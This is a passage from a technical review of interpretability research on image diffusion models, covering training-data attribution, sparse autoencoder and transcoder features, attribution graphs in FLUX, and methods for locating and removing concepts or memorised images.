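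Lin and colleagues explain this by saying that the substitution happens to remove the true noise from the comparison, as DAS does deliberately. Mlodozeniec and colleagues point out that D-TRAK's designers chose the change because it raised the LDS. Neither explanation covers a similar result that Mlodozeniec and colleagues found. When they predicted changes in a standard lower bound on the picture's log-probability, using the ordinary loss in the formula gave better predictions than using the bound itself. Likewise, the loss at a noisy step sometimes predicted changes in the loss at a less noisy step better than that step's own loss did.

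Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested whether the formula failed only because removing many images is too large a change. They halved the importance of the images instead of removing them. The losses at noisier steps now predicted the changes in reverse order, and the correct formula failed completely for the 200 least noisy steps.

Influence functions also predicted that removing training images would lower the loss on a picture about as often as raise it, but removal nearly always raised it. They overestimated the size of the changes too. Neither error necessarily affects the LDS, which depends only on ranking. Mlodozeniec and colleagues conclude that influence functions can find influential training images but are not accurate enough for uses such as copyright disputes, where the size of the effect matters.

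### Larger models

These tests are far smaller than the training of a commercial image model. Lin and colleagues used Stable Diffusion for the ArtBench pictures, but they traced the pictures only to the 12,500 or fewer paintings they had used to fine-tune it through LoRA matrices with 25.5 million weights, not to its original training data. Georgiev and colleagues also saw properties form within a few steps in Stable Diffusion 2, but that experiment did not involve the model's training images.

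The computing time for these estimates grows with the dataset. Calculating K-FAC influence for 50,000 ArtBench pictures took about 52 hours on one GPU, including 19 hours for the training-image gradients. At that rate, the gradients for a billion images would take one GPU about 43 years, even if the network were no larger. A company could spread this work over thousands of GPUs. Checking the estimates is a bigger obstacle because each LDS test requires training many models from scratch. Georgiev and colleagues trained five models on each of 100 subsets, for a total of 500 training runs per dataset.

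Wang and others propose a check that takes less computation, using datasets in which the training images that influenced each picture are known. One way to build them is to fine-tune a large model on a chosen image, then see whether a method traces the new pictures back to it. An image that receives its own round of training probably has much more influence than one among millions, so success on this test may not carry over to ordinary training data.

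When the training set is large enough, a generated picture may not depend, in the counterfactual sense, on any particular training image. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that a model trained on enough images assigned almost the same probability to a given picture whichever half of the data they removed. They cite a study by Kadkhodaie and others in which models trained on sets with no images in common produced nearly identical pictures from the same starting noise. Pictures that reproduce a memorised training image are an exception.

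## Can a diffusion model's computation be broken into meaningful features and circuits?

Attribution connects a picture to prompt words or training images but leaves out the computation in between. To follow that computation, a researcher needs parts that she can name, change and link together. Researchers looked early on at the U-Net's bottleneck, the middle layers where the grid is smallest. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) credits Kwon and colleagues with finding directions there that edit attributes of the picture. Like a direction in a GAN's latent space, such a direction can change a smile, for example, but it doesn't show what else the layer represents or how earlier layers produced the smile.

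Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can supply the inventory, because they learn thousands of features without anyone choosing the attributes in advance.

### Sparse autoencoders on SDXL Turbo

In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on SDXL Turbo, a version of SDXL that needs only one to four denoising steps. Its U-Net contains 11 transformer blocks that read the prompt through cross-attention. The researchers chose the four that most affected the picture: one in the half that shrinks the grid (down.2.1), one in the bottleneck (mid.0) and two in the half that enlarges it (up.0.0 and up.0.1).

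A block's output includes what earlier blocks added, so Surkov and colleagues fitted each SAE to the block's update, its output minus its input. All grid positions share one dictionary, so every feature has a map showing where in the picture it is active. The training data came from 1.5 million prompts, each run for a single denoising step. With a 16 × 16 grid, that gave 384 million vectors per block. The best dictionaries had 5,120 features, of which 160 could be active at each position.

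The researchers switch a feature on in part of a picture by adding a multiple of its direction to the update at the chosen positions. SDXL itself runs the denoiser both with and without the prompt. Adding the feature to both passes weakens its effect, so they add it to the pass with the prompt and subtract it from the other.

### Measuring what the features do

Surkov and colleagues built a test called RIEBench to compare features with other ways of changing activations. One of its cases works as follows.

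1. Generate two pictures from the same starting noise, using prompts that differ in one respect, such as a cute little pig and a cute little bunny.
2. Use a segmentation model to mark the pig in one picture and the bunny in the other.
3. Average each feature's strength over the marked areas, and rank the features by how much more they contribute to the pig than to the bunny.
4. Generate the bunny picture again while adding the leading pig features and subtracting the leading bunny features.

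The ranking compares feature $\rho$'s share of the total strength in the two areas, where $s_\rho$ is its average strength:

$$\gamma_\rho = \frac{s^{\text{pig}}_\rho}{\sum_{\rho'} s^{\text{pig}}_{\rho'}} - \frac{s^{\text{bunny}}_\rho}{\sum_{\rho'} s^{\text{bunny}}_{\rho'}}$$

A feature that makes up 6% of the total in the pig picture and 1% in the bunny picture scores 0.05. A good edit brings the picture closer to the pig prompt, as measured by CLIP, without changing much else. Surkov and colleagues measured the overall change with LPIPS, a learned measure of visual difference. They used 296 prompt pairs covering nine kinds of edit, and checked by hand that both pictures in each pair matched their prompts.

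In eight of the nine categories, SAE features brought the picture closer to the new prompt than individual units did for the same amount of overall change. The exception was deleting an object, where the object often just moved elsewhere. The features also did better than a simple method that copied the block's whole update from one marked area to the other, although that method also worked well. As the researchers transferred more features at normal strength, the results approached those of copying everything. The features' advantage therefore comes from letting researchers transfer only part of what the activations contain.

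The test also gave evidence about what each block does. Most of the features selected for changes of colour, material, background or style came from up.0.1, while most of those selected for other edits, such as changing an object or its pose, came from up.0.0. Surkov and colleagues suggest that down.2.1 sets the overall composition, up.0.0 adds details, and up.0.1 fills in colour, texture and style. The role of mid.0 remained unclear.

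RIEBench gives little support for the claim about composition. Features from down.2.1 had strong effects when the researchers tried them by hand, but the test rarely selected them. The test's design may explain this, because two pictures made from the same noise and nearly the same prompt probably have similar compositions, leaving a composition block little to transfer. Counting selected features also shows where the two runs differ, not how much each block contributed to the edited picture.

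### Features that last for many steps

Training on a single step doesn't address how features change over time. Surkov and colleagues found that their dictionaries still reconstructed activations well in four-step SDXL Turbo and even in SDXL with 20 steps. But a feature active at a late step may have originated much earlier, and applying the same dictionary to each step separately doesn't show when.

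Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2025), in *TIDE*, gave the SAE information about the denoising step $t$. Before encoding an activation $x$, their method rescales and shifts it by amounts that depend on $t$:

$$x_{\text{mod}} = x \odot \big(1 + \text{scale}(t)\big) + \text{shift}(t)$$

This lets one dictionary adjust to activations that vary with the noise level. The measured gain on PixArt, a diffusion transformer, was modest. Averaged over 28 layers, conditioning on the step reduced the reconstruction error on validation data from 0.0123 to 0.0102 and raised the cosine similarity from 0.935 to 0.944. Training on a random sixteenth of the tokens raised the similarity more, to 0.962 without conditioning and 0.964 with it, but did not reduce the error without conditioning.

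Mazur and colleagues tested the same kind of conditioning on transcoders, the sparse networks that predict a sublayer's output from its input. The conditioning made almost no difference for image tokens. For text tokens, removing it doubled the error in one layer and raised the number of active features another layer needed for the same accuracy from 23 to 109.

Conditioning on the step still doesn't identify when a feature first appeared. To address this, Yeung and colleagues trained an SAE on whole trajectories of activations, with one trajectory for each image position. They recorded activations six times during a 50-step run of Stable Diffusion 1.5, about ten steps apart. A linear predictor fitted to each pair of consecutive recordings explained about 67% of the variance in the later one. An SAE trained on the raw series therefore uses much of its capacity to represent information merely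 carried over from earlier recordings.

Their residualised SAE keeps the first activation and replaces each later one with its residual, the part that the linear predictor missed. Suppose a property first appears in the third recording with strength 10, and 90% of its strength carries over from each recording to the next.

| Recording | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0 | 0 | 10 | 9 | 8.1 | 7.3 |
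| Residual | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To describe this property, a feature has to cover four recordings in the raw series but only one in the residuals, the one where the property appeared. In the SAE trained on residuals, 64% of the features had at least three fifths of their effect, measured by squared size, at a single transition, compared with 4% in the SAE trained on raw series.

Yeung and colleagues tested the method by switching prompts at known steps. They took 290 prompt pairs from RIEBench, started each picture with one prompt and switched to the other at one of four steps. They then used a simple classifier to identify the step of the switch from the resulting change in feature strengths. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

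| Dictionary | One feature spans all steps | Accuracy, all features | Accuracy, five features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on residualised trajectories | Yes | 45% | 40% |
| Trained on raw trajectories | Yes | 31% | 33% |
| Shared by all steps, applied separately | Yes | 35% | 32% |
| Separate dictionary for each step's residuals | No | 63% | 42% |

Separate dictionaries did best when the classifier was given all the features, because each feature belongs to one step and its activation reveals which step it is. But they can't show how a feature develops unless researchers match features between dictionaries afterwards.

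Earlier switches also change the picture more, so a classifier could use the size of the change instead of its content. When Yeung and colleagues scaled all the changes to the same size, accuracy fell to 27% for the raw trajectories and rose to 54% for the residualised ones. They also compared their method with a TIDE-style dictionary on a diffusion transformer. With five features, their method identified the switch in 62% of cases, compared with 54% for the TIDE-style dictionary and 33% for guessing. Correcting for size removed this lead, but not the larger lead their method had with all the features (80% to 51%).

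Capturing this timing information makes the reconstruction of the raw activations less accurate, with 47% of their variance explained instead of 58%. The five features that changed most also didn't indicate the kind of edit.

### Tracing a feature back to its sources

Finding a circuit requires knowing how features in one layer produce those in the next, which a list of each layer's features doesn't show. The main obstacle is the multilayer perceptron (MLP), the sublayer that follows attention in each transformer block and transforms each token separately through many non-linear units. An SAE feature usually involves many of these units, and each unit's response depends on which other features are present, so the effect of one feature on another can't be read from the weights.

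Mazur and colleagues replaced the MLPs in part of FLUX.1[schnell], a four-step image model, with transcoders. A transcoder computes a few active features from the MLP's input and adds up their directions to approximate its output:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x_{\text{mod}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad TC(x,t) = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The ReLU function sets negative values to zero, and $x_{\text{mod}}$ is the input after the same kind of step-dependent scaling that TIDE uses. The model's first 19 blocks keep image and text tokens in separate streams that interact only through attention. The researchers trained 32 transcoders, one for each stream in each of the first 16 blocks. Each had 49,152 features, and on average between 23 and 605 were active per token.

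Transcoders allowed this tracing without being less accurate than SAEs. Mazur and colleagues trained SAEs and transcoders with the same architecture on both streams at three blocks. In all six comparisons, the transcoders approximated the MLP's output as well as the SAEs or slightly better, with the same number of active features, even though the SAEs received that output as their input.

The method traces the sources of a target feature by making the rest of the computation linear for one prompt and one denoising step.

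1. Run the original model and record its activations.
2. Hold the attention weights at their recorded values, so that attention becomes a fixed weighted sum.
3. Hold fixed the number by which each normalisation layer divides.
4. Replace each MLP's output with its active transcoder features plus a recorded error, which is the difference between the MLP's true output and the transcoder's.

The target's value before its ReLU, $h^*$, is then a sum:

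$$h^* = b^* + \sum_i z_i w_i + \sum_j e_j + \sum_k r_k$$

Here $z_i$ is the strength of an earlier feature, and $w_i$ is how much one unit of that feature raises the target along all the fixed routes. The terms $e_j$ come from the transcoders' errors, $r_k$ come from the prompt and noisy-image vectors that enter the first block, and $b^*$ is a constant. A single backward pass, which computes gradients, gives all the contributions.

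Suppose the target is a feature for red in the image, the prompt asks for a white stop sign, and only three sources matter.

| Source | Strength | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text feature active on "stop sign" | 5 | 0.6 | +3.0 |
| Text feature active on "white" | 4 | −0.5 | −2.0 |
| Transcoder error | – | – | +0.4 |
| Total | | | +1.4 |

If the constant is −0.2, the target's value is 1.2, so the red feature is active despite the request for white. The numbers are invented, but Mazur and colleagues found this pattern of competing contributions in FLUX for the same prompt. In their graph, the association between stop signs and red outweighed the word "white".

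Repeating the calculation for each source gives a graph of features and the links between them. The number of links grows quickly, so the researchers allow at most 1,000 backward passes, starting with the most influential features. One graph takes about 40 minutes on an H100 GPU. The graph for an image feature typically has about 10,000 nodes, because a feature counts separately at every position. The researchers then merge the positions and discard weak nodes and links, which leaves a median of 310 nodes. Merging can hide opposing effects, since a feature that contributes +2 at one position and −2 at another totals zero.

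### What happened when researchers changed the features

Mazur and colleagues used the graphs to predict which interventions would alter the picture. They tested the predictions in ten experiments with 4,099 pairs of pictures. Both pictures in a pair started from the same noise, but only one was made with an intervention. Annotators answered a fixed question about each pair without knowing which intervention it showed. Five experiments had three annotators, and the other five had only one.

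| Intervention | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress "cat" text features in the first two of four steps | Cat disappears in 72.2% | Same change in the last two steps: 0% |
| Suppress features for the context of a baseball bat | Object keeps its shape but loses its identity in 87.5% | Suppress features active on the words "baseball bat": 27.1% |
| Suppress dog features and invert a feature that inhibits cats | Dog turns into a cat in 36.1% | Dog features alone: 2.8%; inhibiting feature alone: 0% |
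| Suppress a reflection feature in layer 11 | Reflecting surface stays intact in 86.4% of pictures with a weaker reflection | Related feature in layer 12: 37.5% |
| Amplify "right" and suppress "left" | Red object moves to the right half in 85% | Suppress "left" alone: 39% |

In the bat experiment, the graph revealed context features that a search for features active on "baseball bat" would have missed, because they were active on words such as "batter" and "glove". However, the measured success rate depends on how the pictures are labelled. It was 87.5% with the annotators' labels but 37.5% with those of a vision-language model, which often still labelled an object as a bat where the annotators labelled it as a plain stick. The model's labels matched the annotators' much more closely in most of the other experiments.

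The dog experiment suggests that drawing a cat requires suppressing an inhibiting feature as well as the dog features. It doesn't fully isolate the inhibiting feature's effect, because the combined intervention also suppressed the dog features less strongly than the dog-only intervention did.

The interventions were also extreme. To suppress a feature, the researchers multiplied its activation by a negative number, often between −15 and −80. A transcoder's activations are never negative, so this creates states that don't occur in normal generation. Such a test shows that the picture is sensitive to a feature's direction, but not how much the feature affects the picture at its usual strength. Large interventions don't always change the picture, though. In the reflection experiment, suppressing two features that ranked low in the graph left all 85 pictures unchanged.

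The result for cats fits a broader pattern in the graphs. Across 20 image features, text sources accounted for 89.9% of the total attribution at the first step and 5.4% at the last. In FLUX.1[dev], the share fell from 77.9% to 6.1%. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, it fell from 91.5% to only 36.1%, so the prompt's direct influence lasted longer. Part of the shift is unsurprising, since the image tokens start as noise and have little to contribute at first.

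### Do graphs choose better features than simpler methods?

An intervention on a set of features might work better just because it changes more of them. To test this, Mazur and colleagues compared several ways of choosing four features to suppress when a picture shows an object in its usual red instead of the requested colour. Every set included the same red image feature and differed only in its three text features. The table gives the results for eight prompts with 30 pictures each.

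| Features suppressed | Requested colour | Still red | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 62.9% | 0.8% |
| Red image feature only | 56.2% | 43.8% | 0.0% |
| Plus the three most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 35.4% | 0.4% |
| Plus the three that differ most from a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 0.8% | 75.8% |
| Plus the three most often active with the red feature | 76.7% | 1.7% | 21.7% |
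| Plus three chosen from the graph | 82.1% | 4.2% | 13.8% |

Choosing features with the graph did 5.4 points better than choosing features that are often active together, but the difference was not statistically significant. One annotator judged that using the graph destroyed fewer objects, by 7.9 points, but this gap shrank to a non-significant 2.5 points when the vision-language model labelled the same pictures. Of the 33 objects destroyed with the graph's features, 30 came from a single prompt, for a blue strawberry. Redness may be part of what makes a strawberry recognisable, so removing everything associated with red can remove the fruit.

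The advantage was clearer in the two other models. For FLUX.1[dev], the graph's features produced the requested colour in 81.9% of pictures that originally came out red, compared with 62.7% for features often active together. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the figures were 65.7% and 41.4%. The graph's features also destroyed far fewer objects in both models, although the rate for Stable Diffusion was still 33.3%. All these labels came from the vision-language model.

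Some features didn't have the effects their names suggested. For prompts that asked for five objects, the unmodified model drew 5.3 on average. Amplifying the "five" features raised this to 6.4, while amplifying "three" gave 4.3 and "seven" gave 8.1. The features therefore carry information about larger and smaller quantities, but don't set an exact number. For prompts such as "a room without a cat", features for emptiness were active in the text stream, yet only 12.5% of pictures had no cat when these features were amplified, compared with 8.75% without any change. Suppressing the cat features removed the cat from every picture.

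Mazur and colleagues found their cases by inspecting roughly 2,000 features and building about 150 graphs. They kept a graph if it suggested a testable hypothesis, whether or not the test later succeeded. Even so, the success rates apply to cases that looked promising, so they don't show how often an arbitrary graph would lead to a useful intervention.

### Does an exact sum explain the original model?

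The method guarantees that the contributions to a target add up exactly before the researchers discard any, however poor the transcoders are. If a transcoder always output zero, its recorded error would equal the MLP's whole output, and the sum would still be correct. The share of the total that comes from named features is a better measure. Features accounted for 84% of the total for text targets but only 46% for image targets, where errors made up 30%, the input vectors 12%, and discarded contributions the rest.

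Mazur and colleagues also replaced all 32 MLPs with transcoders at every step, without correcting their errors. The resulting images had an average cosine similarity of 0.78 to the originals in the model's compressed image space. They kept their overall composition, but textures, small objects and sharp edges changed. The transcoders therefore capture much of what these MLPs do.

Even with perfect transcoders, the sum would describe the model only at one recorded input. In the stop-sign example, according to the sum, removing the "stop sign" feature lowers the target from 1.2 to −1.8. In the original model, the same removal could also change where later layers attend. If this changed the weight on the route from "white" from −0.5 to −0.1, the target would end at −0.2. The sum's prediction for the intervention would then be wrong by 1.6, even though the sum was exact for the recorded input.

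Mazur and colleagues checked how much this matters by removing individual features from the original FLUX and measuring the effect on other features. For 30 targets, they compared the sizes of these effects with the influence the graphs predicted. The rank correlation averaged 0.66 for graphs built with 500 backward passes and 0.69 for those built with 1,500. The graphs are therefore an informative but far from exact guide to which connections matter most in the original model. The comparison used absolute values, so it doesn't test whether the graphs correctly predict whether one feature raises or lowers another.

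A graph also covers only a small part of the process that makes a picture. It explains one feature in one stream and layer, at one position and step. Building graphs for a single image feature at all 1,024 positions and four steps would take one H100 about 114 days. The transcoders cover only 16 of FLUX.1's 57 blocks. They don't cover the 38 later blocks that process text and image tokens together, and a feature must act through these blocks to affect the finished picture. The interventions test a feature's effect on the finished picture, because the later blocks run unchanged, but the graphs don't explain how that effect comes about.

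### A diffusion model whose algorithm can be checked

Nobody knows what algorithm FLUX should use to draw a cat, so there is no correct circuit to compare a graph with. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) chose a task with a known solution. They trained a one-layer diffusion transformer to add the numbers 0 to 22, represented by pictures of the letters A to W. Given pictures of two letters, the model had to generate the letter for their sum, starting again from 0 after 22. For example, P (15) plus K (10) is 25, which becomes 2, or C.

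The researchers held out a tenth of the number pairs from training. The model soon got the training pairs right but stayed near chance on the held-out pairs for a long time, then suddenly became almost perfect on them. This delayed generalisation, called grokking, suggests that the model had learned a rule instead of only memorising answers.

A known rule for this task places the numbers around a circle, so that adding numbers means adding angles. The number 15 is 15/23 of a turn and 10 is 10/23. Together they make one full turn plus 2/23, which is the position of 2. To calculate the combined angle, a network can use a standard identity:

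$$\cos\big(w(a+b)\big) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

Here $w = 2\pi k/23$, where the frequency $k$ is a whole number. The network must therefore represent each number by its sine and cosine, then multiply a term for one number by a term for the other.

Kim and colleagues found both stages. The attention weights and value vectors varied with the numbers mainly at four frequencies, 1, 3, 7 and 9. At the input to the MLP's non-linear units, products such as $\cos(wa)\sin(wb)$ had largely replaced single terms such as $\cos(wa)$. The researchers then estimated which directions in these activations corresponded to the correct answer and tested whether they followed the identity, which requires the two products to have coefficients of equal size and opposite sign. The coefficients for the cosine at frequency 1 nearly matched this, at 138,910 and −139,849. Across the four frequencies,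 the expected products explained 87% to 96% of the variance.

This is a more demanding test than finding a plausible name for a feature, because the formula specifies in advance which terms should appear and with which signs. It also shows a limitation of holding attention fixed, as DifFRACT does. In the small model, the attention weights carry one factor of each product and the value vectors carry the other. A graph with fixed attention weights would treat the first factor as a constant, so it would not explain how the network computed that part of the sum.

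Kim and colleagues also trained a model on 256 different pictures of each letter. The original one-layer design failed to generalise, even when they made it wider. When they added an MLP before the attention layer, the model generalised, reaching 94% accuracy on new pairs. The MLP grouped different pictures of the same letter.

This version generates its answer over 50 denoising steps, so the researchers could test when it does the arithmetic. At a given step, they replaced the unfinished answer with a wrong letter, mixed with noise matching that step, and let generation continue. The model corrected some early replacements, but none from step 20 onwards. The circular pattern in its activations also broke down during generation. The point at which this breakdown accelerated most predicted when correction would fail, with an $R^2$ of 0.84 across different ranges of numbers and two sets of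 handwritten characters. Kim and colleagues interpret this as a change from calculating the answer to refining its appearance. They leave open how far the mechanism extends beyond modular addition.

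## Does locating a concept inside a diffusion model make it possible to remove it?

A company that releases an image model may want it to stop imitating a living artist or copying a particular photograph. Retraining a large model without the relevant pictures costs too much to be practical. The experiments on features suggest that the company could instead find the responsible part of the network and change only that.

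Removing a concept by locating it depends on three claims that people often confuse. The weakest is that changing a component changes whether the concept appears in the model's output. A stronger claim is that the component stores the concept. The strongest is that removing the component deletes the concept, so that no input can bring it back. The first claim can be true without the third, because changing a component may stop some inputs from producing the concept while others still can.

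### Causal tracing

*Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Basu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) adapted causal tracing from research on language models. The method compares three runs of Stable Diffusion for a prompt such as "a house in the style of Van Gogh".

1. The clean run uses the prompt as written and records the activations of every layer.
2. The corrupted run adds random noise to the vector for "Van Gogh", and the style disappears from the picture.
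3. The restored run repeats the corrupted one, but copies in the clean activations of one layer at every denoising step.

If the style returns in the third run, that layer's activations are enough to produce it. To decide whether it had returned, Basu and colleagues measured the CLIP similarity between the picture and the original prompt and applied a cut-off based on human judgements. They tested each of the U-Net's 70 layers on hundreds of prompts about objects, styles, colours and actions.

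Many U-Net layers could restore the picture, and which layers did so depended on the attribute. The first self-attention layer restored style but not objects, colours or actions. Cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters the U-Net, mostly had little effect. In the text encoder, which turns the prompt into vectors before denoising starts, the only place that mattered for all four attributes was the first self-attention layer, at the last token of the subject's name.

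A successful restoration shows that a layer carries information about the style, but the layer may only be passing on what earlier layers computed. The copied activations also come from a run that was already generating the right image. When Basu and colleagues corrupted the whole prompt instead of one name, restoring certain layers still produced something close to the original image. The activations copied into those layers can therefore supply much of an image by themselves, which doesn't show that the layers store general knowledge of Van Gogh.

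### Editing the text encoder

The single location in the text encoder gave Basu and colleagues a small target for an edit, which they called DIFF-QUICKFIX. It changes one weight matrix, the output matrix of that first self-attention layer, so that "Van Gogh" produces the output that "painting" used to produce. If $W_0$ is the old matrix, the new matrix $W$ minimises

$$\sum_i \lVert Wk_i - v_i\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert W - W_0\rVert^2$$

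Here $k_i$ is the matrix's input for the name to remove, $v_i$ is its old output for the replacement, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for changing the weights. The solution has an exact formula, so the edit takes less than a second:

$$W = \Big(\lambda W_0 + \sum_i v_i k_i^\top\Big)\Big(\lambda I + \sum_i k_i k_i^\top\Big)^{-1}$$

This method resembles the GAN edit that replaced domes with trees, but it penalises changes in all directions equally, whereas the GAN edit used the correlations between existing keys to protect other associations. If there is one pair, $k$ has length 1 and $\lambda$ is 0.25, the output for "Van Gogh" moves 80% of the way to the output for "painting". If another artist's name has an input of length 1 whose dot product with $k$ is 0.6, its output shifts by 0.6 × 80%, or 48%, of the same difference. However, Basu and colleagues report that removing Van Gogh's style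 did not harm Monet's.

They also edited the layer to remove objects, remove up to 50 artistic styles at once, and update facts. After they updated the layer for the prompt "president of the United States", the pictures' similarity to a caption naming the former president fell from 0.28 to 0.23, while their similarity to one naming his successor rose from 0.22 to 0.29. The same edit in any of the other 11 self-attention layers of the text encoder had little effect, so causal tracing had found a layer where editing works.

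However, the edit changes only how the model processes a name. It leaves the U-Net's weights unchanged, so whatever the U-Net learned about Van Gogh's style is still there.

### Newer models

*On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Basu, Rezaei and colleagues, 2024) found the single location in the text encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, but not in SDXL or DeepFloyd. SDXL combines two text encoders, and DeepFloyd uses a T5 encoder. The researchers suggest that the single location arises only when a model relies on one CLIP text encoder. In the U-Nets, causal tracing found that about 5% of layers could restore the picture in SDXL, but it found no strong candidates in DeepFloyd.

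A different test, LocoGen, gives a few neighbouring cross-attention layers a prompt without an artist's name, while all the other layers receive the original prompt. If the style disappears, those few layers control it. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, two layers controlled style and another two controlled objects and facts. In SDXL, which has 70 cross-attention layers, three controlled style and five controlled objects. Five evaluators confirmed the expected change in about 93% of 132 pairs of pictures.

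This need not contradict the earlier finding that cross-attention layers matter little, because the two tests measure different things. For example, two layers might both carry information about a style.

| How the layers produce the style | Restore one layer in a corrupted run | Change one layer in a normal run |
|---|---|---|
| Either layer is enough | Style returns | Style stays |
| Both layers are needed | Style does not return | Style disappears |

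Causal tracing finds layers that are each sufficient to restore an object. Stable Diffusion's U-Net has many such layers, so an editor would have to change all of them to remove the object. LocoGen instead looks for layers that are necessary to generate it.

Basu and colleagues then edited the weights of the layers that LocoGen had identified, again with an exact formula. The edits removed styles and objects and updated facts in the Stable Diffusion models and SDXL. They worked better than editing every cross-attention layer. The effect on styles was weaker in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL than in Stable Diffusion 1.5.

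Finding the layers that affect a concept is not enough to make it editable. LocoGen found such layers in DeepFloyd, but the edit still failed there. The layers also varied with the prompt, starting at layer 6 for the British monarch and layer 12 for the American president. The researchers attribute the failure to the text encoder. In a CLIP encoder, each token receives information only from earlier ones, so the last token of a name summarises the whole name. DeepFloyd uses T5, where information flows in both directions, so later tokens also carry information about the subject, and an edit to one token misses that information.

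A more selective version of the edit switched off units within the controlling layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5. Switching off 50 or 100 of 1,280 units weakened an artist's style, but switching off more also reduced image quality, probably because the units carried information about other attributes.

All these models have U-Net denoisers. The closest evidence for diffusion transformers comes from the experiments described earlier, in which Yamamoto and colleagues replaced the outputs of components and Mazur and colleagues suppressed features. Both groups changed activations during generation, so their results show that a few components or features can control a concept, but not that either group deleted it from the model.

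### Suppressing features during generation

In *SAeUron*, Cywiński and Deja (2025) also left the denoiser's weights unchanged. They trained one sparse autoencoder for styles and another for objects, each on a different cross-attention block of Stable Diffusion 1.5, and used the features to block a concept during image generation. To choose the two blocks, they disabled each block in turn and found which one's loss most damaged styles and which one's most damaged objects.

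To find features for a concept $c$, Cywiński and Deja compare prompts that include the concept with prompts that don't. As in RIEBench, a feature ranks highly if it makes up a larger share of the total activity when the concept is present, but they calculate the score separately for each denoising step. One feature was enough for each style, while objects needed between one (cats) and 30 (trees and waterfalls).

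During generation, a chosen feature is left alone unless its strength $f_i$ exceeds its average over all the prompts. If it does, the method replaces the strength with

$$f_i' = \gamma\,\mu_i^{c}(t)\,f_i$$

where $\mu_i^{c}(t)$ is the feature's average strength at denoising step $t$ on prompts that include the concept, and $\gamma$ is a negative number. For cats it was −15. If the cat feature averages 0.4 on cat prompts and has a strength of 0.5 at some position, its new strength is −15 × 0.4 × 0.5 = −3. The method therefore pushes the activations away from the concept.

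In tests on cats, dogs and towers, setting the selected features to zero removed the object from fewer than 9% of pictures, however many features the researchers selected. With negative multipliers, removal reached 97%. Other features, or the part of the activations that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, must also carry information about the object, since otherwise setting the selected features to zero should have been enough. *SAEmnesia* (2025) makes the related criticism that an autoencoder trained without labels can spread one concept over several features, and proposes training it with labels instead.

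### Measuring removal and damage

Cywiński and Deja tested their method on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark with 20 objects and 50 styles that supplies image classifiers to judge each picture. To measure removal, pictures are generated from prompts that name the unwanted concept, and the score is the share in which the classifier no longer recognises it. Two retention scores give the classifiers' accuracy on everything else. When a style is removed, for example, they measure whether the other styles and all the objects still appear correctly. The table includes two methods that retrain weights, SalUn and ESD.

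| Test | SAeUron | SalUn | ESD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted style removed | 95.8% | 86.3% | 98.6% |
| Other styles kept | 99.1% | 90.4% | 81.0% |
| Objects kept | 99.4% | 95.1% | 94.0% |
| Unwanted object removed | 78.8% | 86.9% | 92.2% |
| Other objects kept | 95.5% | 96.4% | 55.8% |
| Styles kept | 95.6% | 99.6% | 44.2% |

SAeUron had the best average over all six scores. In three tests with different combinations of styles, it also blocked 49 of the 50 styles at once with little damage to the remaining one. The removal score can overstate success, though, because it counts any picture the classifier gives another label, even if the picture is spoiled.

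Removing a concept can seriously damage similar ones, even when average accuracy stays high. When Cywiński and Deja removed cats, the classifier recognised 0% of dogs and 3% of rabbits. Accuracy over all 19 other objects would still average about 88%, since most of them, such as waterfalls and sandwiches, have little in common with cats. Removing fish cut accuracy to 4.6% for rabbits and 10.6% for frogs. The method barely worked for people, whom the classifier still recognised in 91.4% of pictures.

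The features help explain the damage to dogs. During the first ten denoising steps, the method selected the same feature for cats and dogs, and this feature was active where the animals' heads would appear. Being able to trace a failure like this is an advantage over retraining the weights, although it doesn't prevent the failure.

To be removable, a concept also needs a recognisable appearance. In a separate test with 4,703 inappropriate prompts, the method cut the exposed body parts detected by a nudity detector from 743 to 18, with little loss of general image quality. But on a broader test covering hate, harassment, violence and similar categories, the share of inappropriate pictures fell only from 46.9% to 44.6%. Cywiński and Deja explain that their features correspond to visual parts, such as ears or whiskers, rather than abstract ideas.

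SAeUron suppresses concepts by design. The original weights still contain everything the model learned, and the block works only while the autoencoder is running. Cywiński and Deja acknowledge that the method is therefore suitable only when users have no direct access to the model.

### Memorised training images

A company may instead want to remove one training image that the model reproduces almost exactly. This differs from removing a concept, because a model that no longer copies a particular photograph of a car should still be able to draw cars.

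In *Finding NeMo*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024) used a method called NeMo to look for the units responsible for copying training images in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They used 500 prompts known to produce memorised images. Some prompts reproduced a whole training image (verbatim memorisation), while others reproduced an image's general composition with some variation (template memorisation).

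1. Run the first denoising step from several different starting noises and compare the results. They are unusually similar for a memorised prompt, because the model heads for the same picture each time.
2. Find units in the cross-attention value layers with unusually strong activations for this prompt, and set them to zero. Add more units until the results are no more alike than for ordinary prompts.
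3. Switch the units back on, layer by layer and then one at a time. Keep only the units that must stay off to prevent the copying.

The median number of units was four for verbatim memorisation and 21 for template memorisation. For 28 prompts, a single unit was enough. Switching off the units reduced the similarity between the generated and original images from 0.83 to 0.09 for verbatim prompts, while switching off the same number of random units left it at 0.80. Even switching off 750 units hardly changed general image quality.

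These numbers are small partly because the third step discards every unit that isn't needed to stop the copying. Before that step, the medians were 26.5 and 674.5. Disabling one part of a process can stop the whole process, so finding a few units that stop the copying when disabled doesn't show that only those units take part in it.

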